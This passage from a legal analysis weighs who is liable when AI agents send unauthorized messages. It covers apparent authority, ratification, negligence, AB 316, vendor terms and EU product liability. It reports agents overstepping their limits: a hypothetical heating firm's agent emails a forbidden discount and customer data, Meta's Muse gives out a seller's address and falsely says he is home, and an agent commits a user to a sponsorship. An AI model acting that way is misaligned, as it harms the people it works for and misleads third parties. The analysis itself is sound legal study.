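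The US Supreme Court dealt with a message of this kind in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The Society published safety codes for boilers. A volunteer who chaired one of its committees and had ties to a competitor of Hydrolevel helped produce a letter on the Society's stationery suggesting that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. The competitor's salespeople used the letter to discourage customers, which worked because readers took it for the Society's opinion. The Court held the Society liable under antitrust law, even though the Society had not approved the letter or gained from it.

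Kolt quotes a warning that if a principal's liability for torts depended on how closely it controlled the agent, operators could escape liability by failing to control their AI. That is a real danger under the ordinary rule for employees, where control over the work is central. Section 7.08 addresses part of this problem because it depends on appearances, so a business gains nothing under it by leaving its software unsupervised.

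Section 7.08, however, assumes an agent who has committed a tort, and software cannot commit one. To apply the section by analogy, a court would have to ask whether the message would have been a tort if a human clerk had sent it. Suppose the heating firm's AI agent falsely tells a customer that a named local plumber has lost his gas license. If a clerk had said this, it would be defamation, and the firm could be liable. The relevant belief is the customer's belief that the statement came from the firm, and the plumber need not have relied on anything.

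Comparing the AI agent to a human one can help the recipient of a careless false statement. Under the tool view, she may have to prove that the business was careless in testing or running the software. Under the agency view, she could argue that a competent clerk with the same records would not have made the mistake. Fraud is harder to fit into this comparison because it depends on what the sender knew.

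### Choices after the business finds the message

If the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority, the business can still make the deal binding by ratifying it. Its conduct in the first hours after discovering the message can therefore determine whether it is bound.

Honoring the offer is the clearest form of ratification. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who honored the prices that his company's customer-service AI had misquoted. Honoring one wrong price does not commit a business to honor the next. But if the business always honors them, regular customers may start to treat the agent's quotes as reliable, and past dealings of that kind can create apparent authority for later ones.

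Knowingly keeping the customers' payments can also ratify the deals. The heating firm cannot ratify only part of a deal, so it could not hold a customer to her renewal while refusing the 40% that persuaded her to renew. But it could accept one customer's deal and reject another's, since each is a separate contract.

A business avoids ratifying the message if it promptly rejects it, or if it offers something smaller as a gesture of goodwill and makes clear that this is a new offer. It needs some time to find out what its software sent and to whom, but once it knows, the longer it keeps the money, the more its silence looks like approval.

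### The 80% discount

An anonymous February 2026 post on a Reddit forum for UK legal advice, which Hinojosa retells in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, is a good test of this view. A customer of a small UK business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and keep increasing it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot generated a coupon code. The ordering system would not accept the code, so the customer typed it into the comments on an order worth thousands of pounds and paid a deposit. The owner canceled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid.

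Hinojosa argues that businesses should be responsible for their chatbots' promises under apparent authority, because they choose and monitor the software, while customers cannot check what it is allowed to offer. The first element is easy to satisfy here because the shop put the chatbot in front of its customers, and a customer could reasonably believe that a sales chatbot is allowed to give out a small discount code.

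The customer's position at 80% is much weaker. An hour of pressing for more suggests that the customer was testing how far the software would go, and a person who had pushed a shop assistant that far would have good reason to wonder whether the owner knew. The checkout then rejected the code, which was also a message from the business and contradicted the chatbot. A careful customer would have asked a human before ordering. There may not have been a contract, since in many online sales the customer's order is the offer and the shop is free to decline it. By canceling the order and refunding the customer, the shop also rejected the deal rather than ratifying it.

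The shop would probably win, but the result could be different if an 80% code had appeared after one polite question and worked at checkout. Hinojosa concedes that the customer's own actions made this dispute easier to resolve. The account comes from a single post, and no judge has assessed it. The only chatbot case Hinojosa cites, *Moffatt*, was decided on negligent misrepresentation and did not apply apparent authority. Delaney describes the case law on AI agents as limited.

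### Muse and the keyboard

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, handle a Facebook Marketplace listing for a used keyboard. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting, adds that the buyer, Usman, had brought his wife and daughter. He waited about 20 minutes, thinking the whole time that he was talking to Robb.

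Robb was a private seller, but the same rules on authority would apply to a business. Muse may have acted within its actual authority. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that this was still unclear while Meta investigated. *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reported Meta's position that Muse usually asks for permission. According to the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, which gives the most detail on the settings, Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, told Muse to keep its messages "short, casual, and human", and chosen "Allow Always" when it asked for permission to run the listing. He understood this to cover routine replies and expected to approve any offer himself.

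Kolt notes that a human agent must interpret a principal's instructions reasonably and may have to ask for clarification. A friend with Robb's instructions might well have given the address to a buyer who had agreed to collect the keyboard, because the buyer would need it. The blog reports an offer of CA$10 for the keyboard, which was listed at CA$15. Some friends would have accepted that offer and others would have checked with Robb first. No sensible friend would have told Usman that Robb was at home without knowing whether he was.

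Each message therefore has to be considered separately. Even if Muse had no actual authority to lower the price, Usman had no reason to be suspicious of a third off a cheap keyboard, since sellers on Marketplace haggle all the time. He could reasonably claim the keyboard for CA$10, though a court would probably value that claim at about CA$5. His main loss was the wasted evening, and to recover for that he would have to rely on the false message that Robb was at home. According to Sataua, the two men made amends.

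### One entity or two

Usman's mistake about whom he was talking to exposes a weakness in the agency view. Apparent authority protects a person's belief about an agent's authority, but Mik doubts that customers see two parties, and someone who does not perceive an agent has no such belief. Usman saw only Robb, so on a strict reading he could not rely on apparent authority at all. Mik thinks the doctrine fits even less well when the software works invisibly in the background, or when two AI agents deal with each other.

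One reply is that this reading oddly protects a buyer who thinks an assistant is writing but not one who thinks the seller is writing in person, although the second buyer has more reason to trust the message. Another reply is that customers of a company always know that somebody or something must act for it, even if they never think about who. When they accept an offer from "the company", they assume that whoever made it was allowed to.

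In 2011 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar problem, an eBay sale that a man had listed through his wife's account without her involvement. The court applied the agency rules by analogy to someone who acts under another person's name, so it did not matter that the buyer had seen only one party. The buyer still lost, because careless storage of a password was not enough to establish apparent authority (*Anscheinsvollmacht*). German law generally requires that the principal could have discovered and prevented the conduct with proper care, and that it went on for some time or happened repeatedly.

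This rule gives more weight to the principal's fault than the American one, and a first rogue message might not satisfy it. But a business that deliberately assigns its inbox to an AI agent has done much more than leave a password unsecured. A German court could treat that assignment as a grant or announcement of authority, in which case it would not need *Anscheinsvollmacht*.

Mik could answer that these replies stretch agency law to reach a result the tool view gives directly. That objection is fair when the message appears to come from the company itself. The agency approach is most useful when the recipient can see a particular role, such as "delivery support", because the role helps show which promises were believable.

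### Labels and disclaimers

An "AI assistant" label weakens Mik's objection, since it shows the customer that something other than the company's management is writing. But the label does not by itself reduce what the customer can reasonably believe, because, like "trainee", it describes the sender without specifying which prices the sender may agree to.

Such labels are becoming a legal requirement in Europe. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, to design systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date this duty begins to apply. Article 50 does not settle whether the AI's promises bind anyone, so a business cannot escape a contract by showing that its chatbot carried the required label,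 nor does a missing label automatically create a contract.

A disclaimer can be more effective if it is specific. "This assistant cannot agree discounts; only prices shown at checkout are valid" works like a sign on a shop counter. A customer who reads it before accepting an offer can hardly claim to believe that the assistant has authority to change the price. In *Overbrooke Estates v Glencombe Properties* (1974), an English court gave effect to a notice in an auction catalog that the auctioneers had no authority to make statements about the property. "AI can make mistakes" is much weaker because it warns customers about accuracy in general without helping them recognize which reply to doubt.

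The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers additional protection by listing contract terms that may be unfair, including terms that limit a trader's obligation to respect commitments made by its agents. Whether "agents" includes software is an open question, but excluding it would be strange on the agency view. Hinojosa opposes boilerplate disclaimers, arguing that a business should not present a chatbot as its official support channel and then disown what it writes. This objection is strongest against a notice that customers cannot rely on anything the assistant writes, because the business would be inviting questions while refusing to take responsibility for any of the answers. A clear limit on discounts still seems defensible.

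### The heating firm under agency rules

Because the heating firm had told its software not to offer refunds, the customers' claims depend on apparent authority. The firm set up the software to write to customers from its usual address, and the offer concerned their own service plans. Their case would be even stronger if the firm had emailed last year's promotion from the same address. The firm's best counterargument is that it used the address for deliveries, and a delivery clerk does not usually set prices. But businesses often send promotions from whatever address they have, and a 40% discount is believable. Most of the 400 customers would probably succeed.

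The attached spreadsheet complicates this slightly, because a customer who found hundreds of strangers' addresses in it might have suspected that someone had hacked the firm. If she suspected this and rushed to accept anyway, she would struggle to show a reasonable belief. But most people would probably conclude that the firm had attached the wrong file to a genuine offer.

The firm's response in the morning determines how much it loses. In English law, a business can generally withdraw an offer if the withdrawal reaches the customer before she accepts. If 30 customers accepted overnight and the firm emails a retraction to everyone at 9 a.m., it would owe those 30 a total of £10,800. If it instead processes renewals from the other 370 as they arrive, knowing why they are renewing, it ratifies those deals as well and owes another £133,200.

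## The view that liability should depend on the care the business took

On the care view, a business should be liable for an unauthorized message only if it was careless in choosing, limiting or supervising its AI agent. Under the tool view and the agency view, a business can be liable even for a message it tried hard to prevent.

Supporters of the care view think the law should treat careful and careless businesses differently, because only the careless ones did something wrong. They also worry that small businesses would give up useful software if no amount of care could protect them from liability. For example, agents at two travel companies might wrongly tell customers that a hotel refunds late cancellations. Supporters would treat the companies differently if one had tested its agent on hundreds of old emails and had an employee read every reply about refunds for the first month, while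 the other had connected its agent to its inbox without testing it or checking its replies.

A business that must pay for every bad message also wants to prevent bad messages, so the incentive argument for this view is weaker than it first appears. But under a standard of care, the business can know when it has done enough. Over time, courts would define how much care is enough for an agent that can email a whole customer list.

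### Ayres and Balkin's argument

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the problem that many legal rules make people liable only if they intended or knew something. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Software has no intentions, so a business might escape such rules by using software to communicate.

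They propose using objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the actor was thinking. Negligence law already does this, and so does contract law, which gives a party's words the meaning a reasonable person would take from them. Where a rule requires intent, courts could also presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In practice, these standards apply to the people and companies that design and use the program.

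Ayres and Balkin also explain why liability sometimes depends on a speaker's state of mind. People who fear being sued for an honest mistake may keep quiet, and the law protects their freedom to speak. Software has no such freedom and does not keep quiet out of fear. The argument is weaker for the business behind the software, which can be deterred from speaking, but that hardly matters for emails about refunds and deliveries.

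The two professors hold a qualified version of the care view. They think a business can be liable for failing to train or supervise its software properly, but also that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". If a business would be strictly liable for a person's act, they think it should also be strictly liable for the same act by software. They add that a business cannot escape a contract its AI agent made by claiming it did not know what the agent was doing. They do not discuss cases where the business had forbidden the contract. The care view therefore mainly concerns liability for harm and leaves much of contract law unchanged.

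### Negligence when the only loss is money

A customer who sues for negligence has to show that the business owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable business would, and that this caused her a foreseeable loss. For most unauthorized messages, the duty is the hardest of these to establish.

If the heating firm's van knocks down a customer's wall, the firm clearly owed her a duty of care. The harm from a careless email is usually pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. English law is much more reluctant to compensate such loss, partly because careless words can reach an unlimited number of people. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, the claimant generally needs a special relationship in which the defendant assumed responsibility toward her. This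 requirement comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which a bank gave a careless credit reference and escaped liability only because it had given it "without responsibility".

A customer who receives an email about her own service plan has a good argument that the firm assumed responsibility for the email's accuracy. That argument is weak for a neighbor who sees the email on a community Facebook page and cancels a plan with another company.

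A business that could easily have checked a message may also lose its claim. In *NRAM v Steel* (2018), a borrower's solicitor emailed the lender and wrongly stated that the borrower was repaying its whole loan. The lender gave up its security without looking at its own file. The UK Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty, because a reasonable lender would have checked. A supplier could lose for the same reason if it relies on a strange email from a customer's AI agent about the terms of their existing contract without checking the contract.

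A message can cause a loss to someone who never receives it. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1995), the House of Lords decided that an employer owes a former employee a duty to take care when writing a reference. If a firm's AI agent answers a reference request and confuses an honest engineer with one the firm dismissed for theft, the honest engineer could sue the firm in negligence.

American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, but many allow them when false information caused the loss. *Acting with AI* lists elements for such a claim that are much like those Moffatt had to prove against Air Canada.

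The claimant must then show that the loss would not have happened but for the carelessness. How hard this is to prove depends on which precaution was missing. If the firm should have required approval for every offer of money, the court can be fairly sure that an employee would have stopped a 40% discount. If the complaint is that the firm tested too little, the claimant must show that more testing would have revealed the fault, and even an expert may be unable to tell. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes a possible answer to this difficulty when several parties were careless. A court may accept that each one "materially contributed" to the damage, even if no single failure was enough to cause it.

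### Precautions a court could weigh

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. English judges weigh similar factors without the formula.

Suppose an email agent has a 1-in-50 chance each year of sending a false offer to every customer, and that such a mailing would cost customers £5,000 in total. The expected loss is £100 a year. A setting that stops the agent from writing to more than 20 people an hour might cost £50 in employee time, so a business that leaves it out is careless. Paying an employee to read every outgoing reply might cost £25,000 a year, which this risk alone would not justify. Nobody knows the probability this exactly, but a business with good test records can estimate it better than one without.

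The cheapest precautions restrict what the agent can do. An instruction not to offer refunds costs nothing, but the agent may not follow it. A filter that holds back every message containing a price or a percentage works even when the agent fails to follow instructions. The business can also limit the agent's access to data, since an agent that answers one customer at a time rarely needs the whole customer list.

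In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposes that an agent should describe any irreversible, financially significant or legally important step and get a person's confirmation before taking it. A single permission at setup does little once an agent has been running for weeks. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading. An employee who approves 300 messages an hour is a weak safeguard, and a court could reasonably ask how many the employee rejected.

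A business has to keep testing its agent after launch. *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the Australian law firm Mallesons, warns that instructions that work with one AI model may fail with another, and that developers have retired some leading models after only a year or two. A business that tested its agent in January and accepted a new model in June may have no tests that apply to the new model. The guide also lists messages to customers, regulators and suppliers among the known risks of AI agents, which makes it harder for a business to argue that it could not have foreseen the problem.

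Logs let staff notice an unusual burst of emails and later find out what went wrong, though they do not stop a message from being sent. A company's own rules can also count against it. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Negligence AI Can Courts Keep Up* points out that claimants may cite internal AI policies as evidence of the care the company owed. If a policy promises human review of every price and the company never reviews any, a claimant could use the policy to argue that the company was careless.

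### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The Taskforce published its final legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), after consulting on a draft earlier in the year. The statement does not bind any court, but Mishcon de Reya expect judges to consider it and probably find it persuasive.

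In its statement, the Taskforce finds "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot deal with failures of AI. Herbosch (2025) reports in *Liability for AI Agents* that many scholars assume it cannot, because AI is opaque and nobody can fully predict what it will do. The Taskforce accepts that these features can make a claim harder to prove, but considers this a familiar difficulty. In its view, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Where nobody was at fault and no contract provides otherwise, the loss generally stays with the person who suffered it.

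Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit at work. The statement rules out vicarious liability for what an AI system does, because software is not a person. But an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI. This covers more cases than it might seem to, because somebody usually configured the agent. If an employee at the heating firm turned off the approval step to clear a backlog, the firm could be liable for that employee's carelessness even if its managers had chosen and tested the agent well.

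According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce added an exception to the final version for "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even without negligence. A duty to send accurate sales emails is unlikely to be non-delegable.

Defamation law fits the care view less well. According to Enyo Law, the Taskforce thinks anyone who manually reviews an AI system's output before publication will be liable as an editor. Skipping the review is not safer, because the Taskforce also thinks a business that deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public may be liable as a publisher. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, adds that several common defences will be unavailable for statements no human reviewed.

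Whittaker notes that the statement expressly excludes data protection and the formation of contracts by AI. It therefore does not directly address the heating firm's spreadsheet or the customers who accepted its offer.

### California's AB 316

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), when a claimant alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The bill added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

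The defendant can still raise any other affirmative defense, which is a defense that can defeat a claim even if the claimant's allegations are true. The section also allows evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that another person or company was at fault. For example, a business can still argue that its vendor caused the problem or that the customer would have lost the money anyway.

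The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers before the final vote, calls the bill barring the autonomy defense "largely preemptive" because no court had yet tested that defense. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would create strict liability, or liability without fault, but the final text does not support that reading. A claimant who sues for negligence must still prove carelessness, and the amendments made clear that other defenses remain available.

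A business may not argue that it is blameless because its agent decided by itself to offer the refund, but it may make the similar argument that it ran 2,000 tests without seeing such an offer and could not have foreseen one. The outcome will then depend heavily on how narrowly the court describes the event. Almost nobody could foresee a 40% discount to 400 customers on a particular night, but anyone could foresee that an email agent might offer something it should not. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries, argues that defendants should not escape liability because the harm came about in an obscure or new way. The UK Taskforce likewise asks whether acts "of the kind in question" were foreseeable.

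AB 316 does not mention authority. A business that denies its agent had authority to make a contract is arguing that the promise was never its own, which is different from blaming the software for harm. The business can probably still make that argument under AB 316, although a court might reject it if it amounts to blaming the software in different words.

### Yao's three classes

Yao would make the standard depend on how the person and the software divided the planning. In pure tool use, the person controls each step, for example by asking for a draft email, reading it and sending it. In collaborative planning, the person usually sets a goal and the software chooses how to reach it, though sometimes the software gives advice and the person acts on it. In autonomous drift, the software pursues an aim nobody gave it.

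A court would classify the harmful step by using the agent's log to check whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of smaller steps connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the harmful step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk line, such as a large payment, without confirmation. The last check shows whether the agent needed confirmation, but does not determine how the step is classified.

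Yao's main example comes from a March 2026 report in the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent messaged a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. Heyneman could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship was a way to reach Heyneman's goal, even though he never approved it.

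Most unauthorized emails belong in the same class. An agent that offers an unauthorized refund to calm an angry customer is still doing its assigned work, but one that starts writing to journalists about its employer's tax affairs has departed from that work.

For collaborative planning, Yao borrows the rule that someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer would be liable instead if it let the agent make commitments without spending caps or approval steps. That may fit the case of Heyneman, who was an ordinary user. But a business that set up its own agent and chose its permissions is also the deployer, so the analogy gives it little protection.

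Yao compares an agent that drifts from its task to an employee who abandons work for a "frolic". The user would no longer be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. This is awkward for messages, because the business pays less the further the agent strays from its job, even though the recipient sees the same company name on the email. Yao's scheme is a proposal about American tort law that nobody has yet tested against court decisions. It does not settle whether the Swiss businessman could have enforced the sponsorship as a contract.

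### Missing evidence and careful businesses

Critics of the care view point out that someone who receives an email cannot see what precautions the business took, because the business holds the settings, test results and logs. Enyo Law expect expert evidence to be central to AI disputes, but few people would hire an expert to pursue a £200 claim. In England such a claim would normally go to the small claims track, where each side usually hands over only the documents it plans to rely on.

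Yao suggests that if logs are missing or selective, the court should draw conclusions against whoever controlled them, or make that party prove it was careful. Judges have long been willing to infer carelessness from some accidents, as in an 1865 case about bags of sugar that fell on a man outside a London warehouse. The Civil Resolution Tribunal did something similar in *Moffatt*, where Air Canada had offered no evidence about its chatbot. But carelessness is harder to infer from an AI agent's mistake, because even a carefully tested agent makes mistakes, while bags almost never fall from a well-run warehouse. Inferring carelessness from the mistake alone would turn the care view into strict liability. Shifting the burden of proof is better because a business could still avoid liability by proving it was careful.

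The other objection is that if the business took reasonable care, the loss stays with an innocent recipient who only read an email. The business chose to use the agent, profits from it, and can buy insurance. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

A defender of this view can argue that a business may be careless in choosing to use an agent at all. Ayres and Balkin include "choices to use AI in the first place" among the risks the law should regulate. If no affordable precaution makes an agent safe enough to discuss prices, a reasonable business would not let it do so. A defender can also point out that negligence law leaves people to bear their losses from other accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

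Neither answer fully addresses the comparison with a human clerk, whose careless statements the employer generally has to pay for. A business that uses well-tested software may pay nothing, and Ayres and Balkin want to avoid reducing its duty in this way. Supporters of the care view could adopt their principle and hold the software to the standard of a competent clerk, but a business could then be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

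### The heating firm's precautions

The heating firm would probably look careless. It told the agent not to offer refunds but apparently relied on the agent to follow that instruction. The agent was meant to answer individual questions about deliveries, yet it could email 400 people in one night and attach a file of customer details. A limit on outgoing emails or a block on attachments would have been cheap. With a limit of 20 emails an hour, an offer that started going out at 5 a.m. would have reached 80 customers by 9 a.m.

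Judged by Yao's questions, the offer looks like drift if the agent took it from last year's promotion, because a mass discount on service plans does not help answer questions about deliveries. A refund offered to one customer whose boiler arrived late would have been collaborative planning. English courts do not use these categories, and the firm's own carelessness would matter in either case.

Even so, the firm would owe far less in negligence than in contract. As with misrepresentation, a customer who would have renewed at £900 anyway has lost nothing. If 25 of the 400 turned down the competitor's £700 plan because of the offer, the firm would owe them £200 each, or £5,000 in total. Under the tool or agency view, it could owe £144,000. A supporter of the care view can call the smaller figure fair because it covers what people lost. The other customers would answer that the firm made them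 a promise and should keep it, whatever precautions it took.

Suppose the firm had limited the agent to one reply at a time, held back every message that mentioned money, and tested both controls that week, but a hidden fault in the mail provider's system let the 400 emails through. The firm would have a good defense to a negligence claim, and the 25 customers might have to bear their own losses. But it could lose that defense if staff saw the emails at 9 a.m. and sent no correction until the next day, because a customer who turned down the £700 plan that afternoon could blame the delay for their loss.

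## The view that developers and vendors should share the responsibility

On this view, the companies that make and supply an AI agent should bear part of the loss when it sends an unauthorized message. Supporters can accept that the deploying business is also responsible, but they object to making it solely responsible for software it did not design and cannot inspect.

The heating firm could write instructions for its agent, limit its access and read its emails. But it had no good way to learn how reliably the underlying model obeys an instruction such as "do not offer refunds". If the agent breaks that instruction once in every 10,000 emails and the firm sends 7,000 a year, the firm has roughly an even chance of seeing no failure in its first year. The developer can run the same instruction through millions of simulated conversations, retrain the model on the failures, and supply the improved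 version to every customer.

The developer or vendor can also spread the cost of prevention across its customers. Suppose 10,000 businesses each pay a vendor £3,000 a year for the same agent, and each year one in 500 loses £50,000 because the agent sends a mass mailing. Those 20 incidents cost £1 million, an average of £100 per business. A £200,000 redesign that halved the number of incidents would save £500,000 a year. No single business would pay £200,000 to reduce its expected annual loss by £50, but the vendor could fund the redesign by charging each customer £20 more.

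### Lee's shadow principals

The agency view treats the deploying business as the only principal. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that this leaves out the developer. It calls developers "shadow principals" because they have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an AI agent, even while the agent supposedly acts for its user.

For example, a developer might train a model to keep people happy, and a heating firm might use that model as its agent and tell it not to offer refunds. When a customer complains that her boiler is late, the agent offers her a refund anyway, because the developer's training has more effect than the firm's instruction. Neither the firm nor the customer knows about the training, and the customer doesn't know about the instruction either.

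Agency law allows one agent to have two principals. An estate agent, for example, may act for both the buyer and the seller, but only if both know about it and agree. Lee thinks that a developer's hidden influence undermines the goals of agency law, and that the law has no adequate way to deal with it. Lee would keep agency law but adapt it to include developers.

*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the same term more broadly, to include platform providers and advertisers. This easily explains why a shopping agent might favor an advertiser's products, since somebody other than the user profits. The heating firm's discount is harder to explain this way, because the developer gained nothing from it.

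Influence alone also seems too little to make a company a principal. A college shapes how its graduates work, but it is not responsible for the promises they make to customers years later. Lee's best reply is probably that a developer's influence is "persistent", since the developer can change how an agent behaves after a business has started using it, while a college's influence mostly ends at graduation.

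### Paying the customer and bearing the cost

The business that must compensate the recipient may not be the one that finally bears the cost. A customer who accepted the 40% offer wants £360 from the heating firm she renewed with, and she may never have heard of the vendor. The firm can pay her and then try to recover the money from the vendor, which can pursue the developer. The CMA's guidance that a business cannot blame its supplier concerns only what the business owes its customers.

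A direct claim against the vendor matters most to the customer when the firm cannot pay. If the firm becomes insolvent, its right to recover from the vendor becomes an asset for all its creditors, including its bank and landlord. The customer would have to share the proceeds with them, but she could keep whatever she recovered through a direct claim.

When two companies are liable to the same person for the same damage, the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the one that pays recover a fair share from the other. The Act is unlikely to help the heating firm, because it applies only if the vendor is also liable to the customers. The vendor promised them nothing and probably owed them no duty of care over purely financial loss. The firm will have to rely mainly on its contract with the vendor.

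### Vendor contracts

Developers' standard terms put most of the responsibility on the customer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover its personal agents, called Dots, and related features. The terms make customers "responsible for actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf" and require them to provide suitable oversight, which includes reviewing the agents' communications. The clause makes no exception for a message the customer had forbidden.

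Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its models, including vendors that build products on them. The customer must evaluate whether the model's output is suitable before using or sharing it, and decide where a person should review it. The customer must also warn its users that factual statements in the output may be false. If an agent sends 400 emails overnight, nobody has time to evaluate them first unless the vendor or the heating firm has built in a check.

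Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid "in the previous 12 months". It also excludes liability for several kinds of loss, including lost profits, revenue and anticipated savings. These limits apply even to negligence, as far as the law allows. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a similar 12-month cap from the developer Cohere.

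The indemnities in these documents are narrow. Anthropic promises to defend customers against claims that their authorized use of its services, or the resulting output, violates intellectual property rights, and the cap does not apply to that promise. OpenAI's service terms describe an indemnity for intellectual property claims, but a customer can lose it by disabling or ignoring safety features. These indemnities might cover a business if its agent copied a photographer's picture into an email, but neither would cover a discount the agent invented.

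The heating firm's contract is with its vendor, so the firm probably could not rely on the developer's terms even if they were more generous. Vendors have good reason to impose similar limits, because a vendor that promised more than its developer does would have to cover the difference itself. A dispute between the vendor and the developer can also be inconvenient. A UK vendor that uses Anthropic's models contracts with Anthropic's Irish company under Irish law, and must generally take disputes to arbitration in Dublin.

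A cap also weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent mistakes. In the example of 10,000 businesses, a cap of one year's fees would limit the 20 annual claims to £60,000 in total. Halving the incidents would save the vendor £30,000 a year in claims, so liability alone would not justify a £200,000 redesign. The vendor might still pay for it to protect its reputation, but buyers can't easily compare how often different agents break their instructions.

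### Product liability

Under product liability law, a developer could be liable even to people it has no contract with. In the United States, according to *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2025), a person harmed by a defective product can claim against anyone in the supply chain without proving negligence. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. If the harm came from a service, the claimant usually has to prove negligence. An AI agent that runs on the vendor's servers could plausibly count as either a product or a service.

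The European Union has settled much of that question in its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024. The directive expressly defines software as a product, whether the user installs it or uses it over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for a defective AI model as the maker of a component, and a vendor can be liable for the finished agent. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects later introduced by software updates under its control. None of them can use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive.

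These rules are strict, but they rarely apply to unauthorized messages because they cover only certain kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The rules exclude property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. The directive's introductory text gives "pure economic loss" and privacy infringements as examples of harm that does not by itself create liability.

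If the heating firm were in the EU, it would therefore have no claim, both because it is a company and because it lost only money. Its customers are individuals, but the one who turned down a £700 plan also lost only money. The firm's accidental disclosure of her address would not give her a claim either.

A message that led to an injury could be different. Suppose an Irish firm's agent tells a customer that it is safe to keep using a boiler with a blocked flue, and carbon monoxide poisons her. The new directive covers her injury, but she must still show that a defective product caused it. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that its agent's advice is also just information. The customer could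 reply that the software that generated the advice is itself a product and was unsafe. Her argument seems better, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

The directive does not bind the UK. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's earlier directive, does not cover purely financial loss either, so it would not help the heating firm's customers.

### Mobley v. Workday

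The company that supplies an AI agent can be a legal agent, although the AI agent itself cannot. The leading American example is a 2023 lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He alleges that companies using the platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his applying (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies that its technology considers race, age or disability.

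American federal discrimination laws apply to employers' agents as well as to employers. In July 2024, the federal court for Northern California allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. It also distinguished Workday's alleged role from the role of software that applies an employer's criteria by rote.

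In June 2026, the court went further under California law. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, it rejected Workday's argument that the company could not be liable if the employer using its software would not be. The court reasoned that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. The ruling decided whether the claims could proceed, not whether Workday had discriminated.

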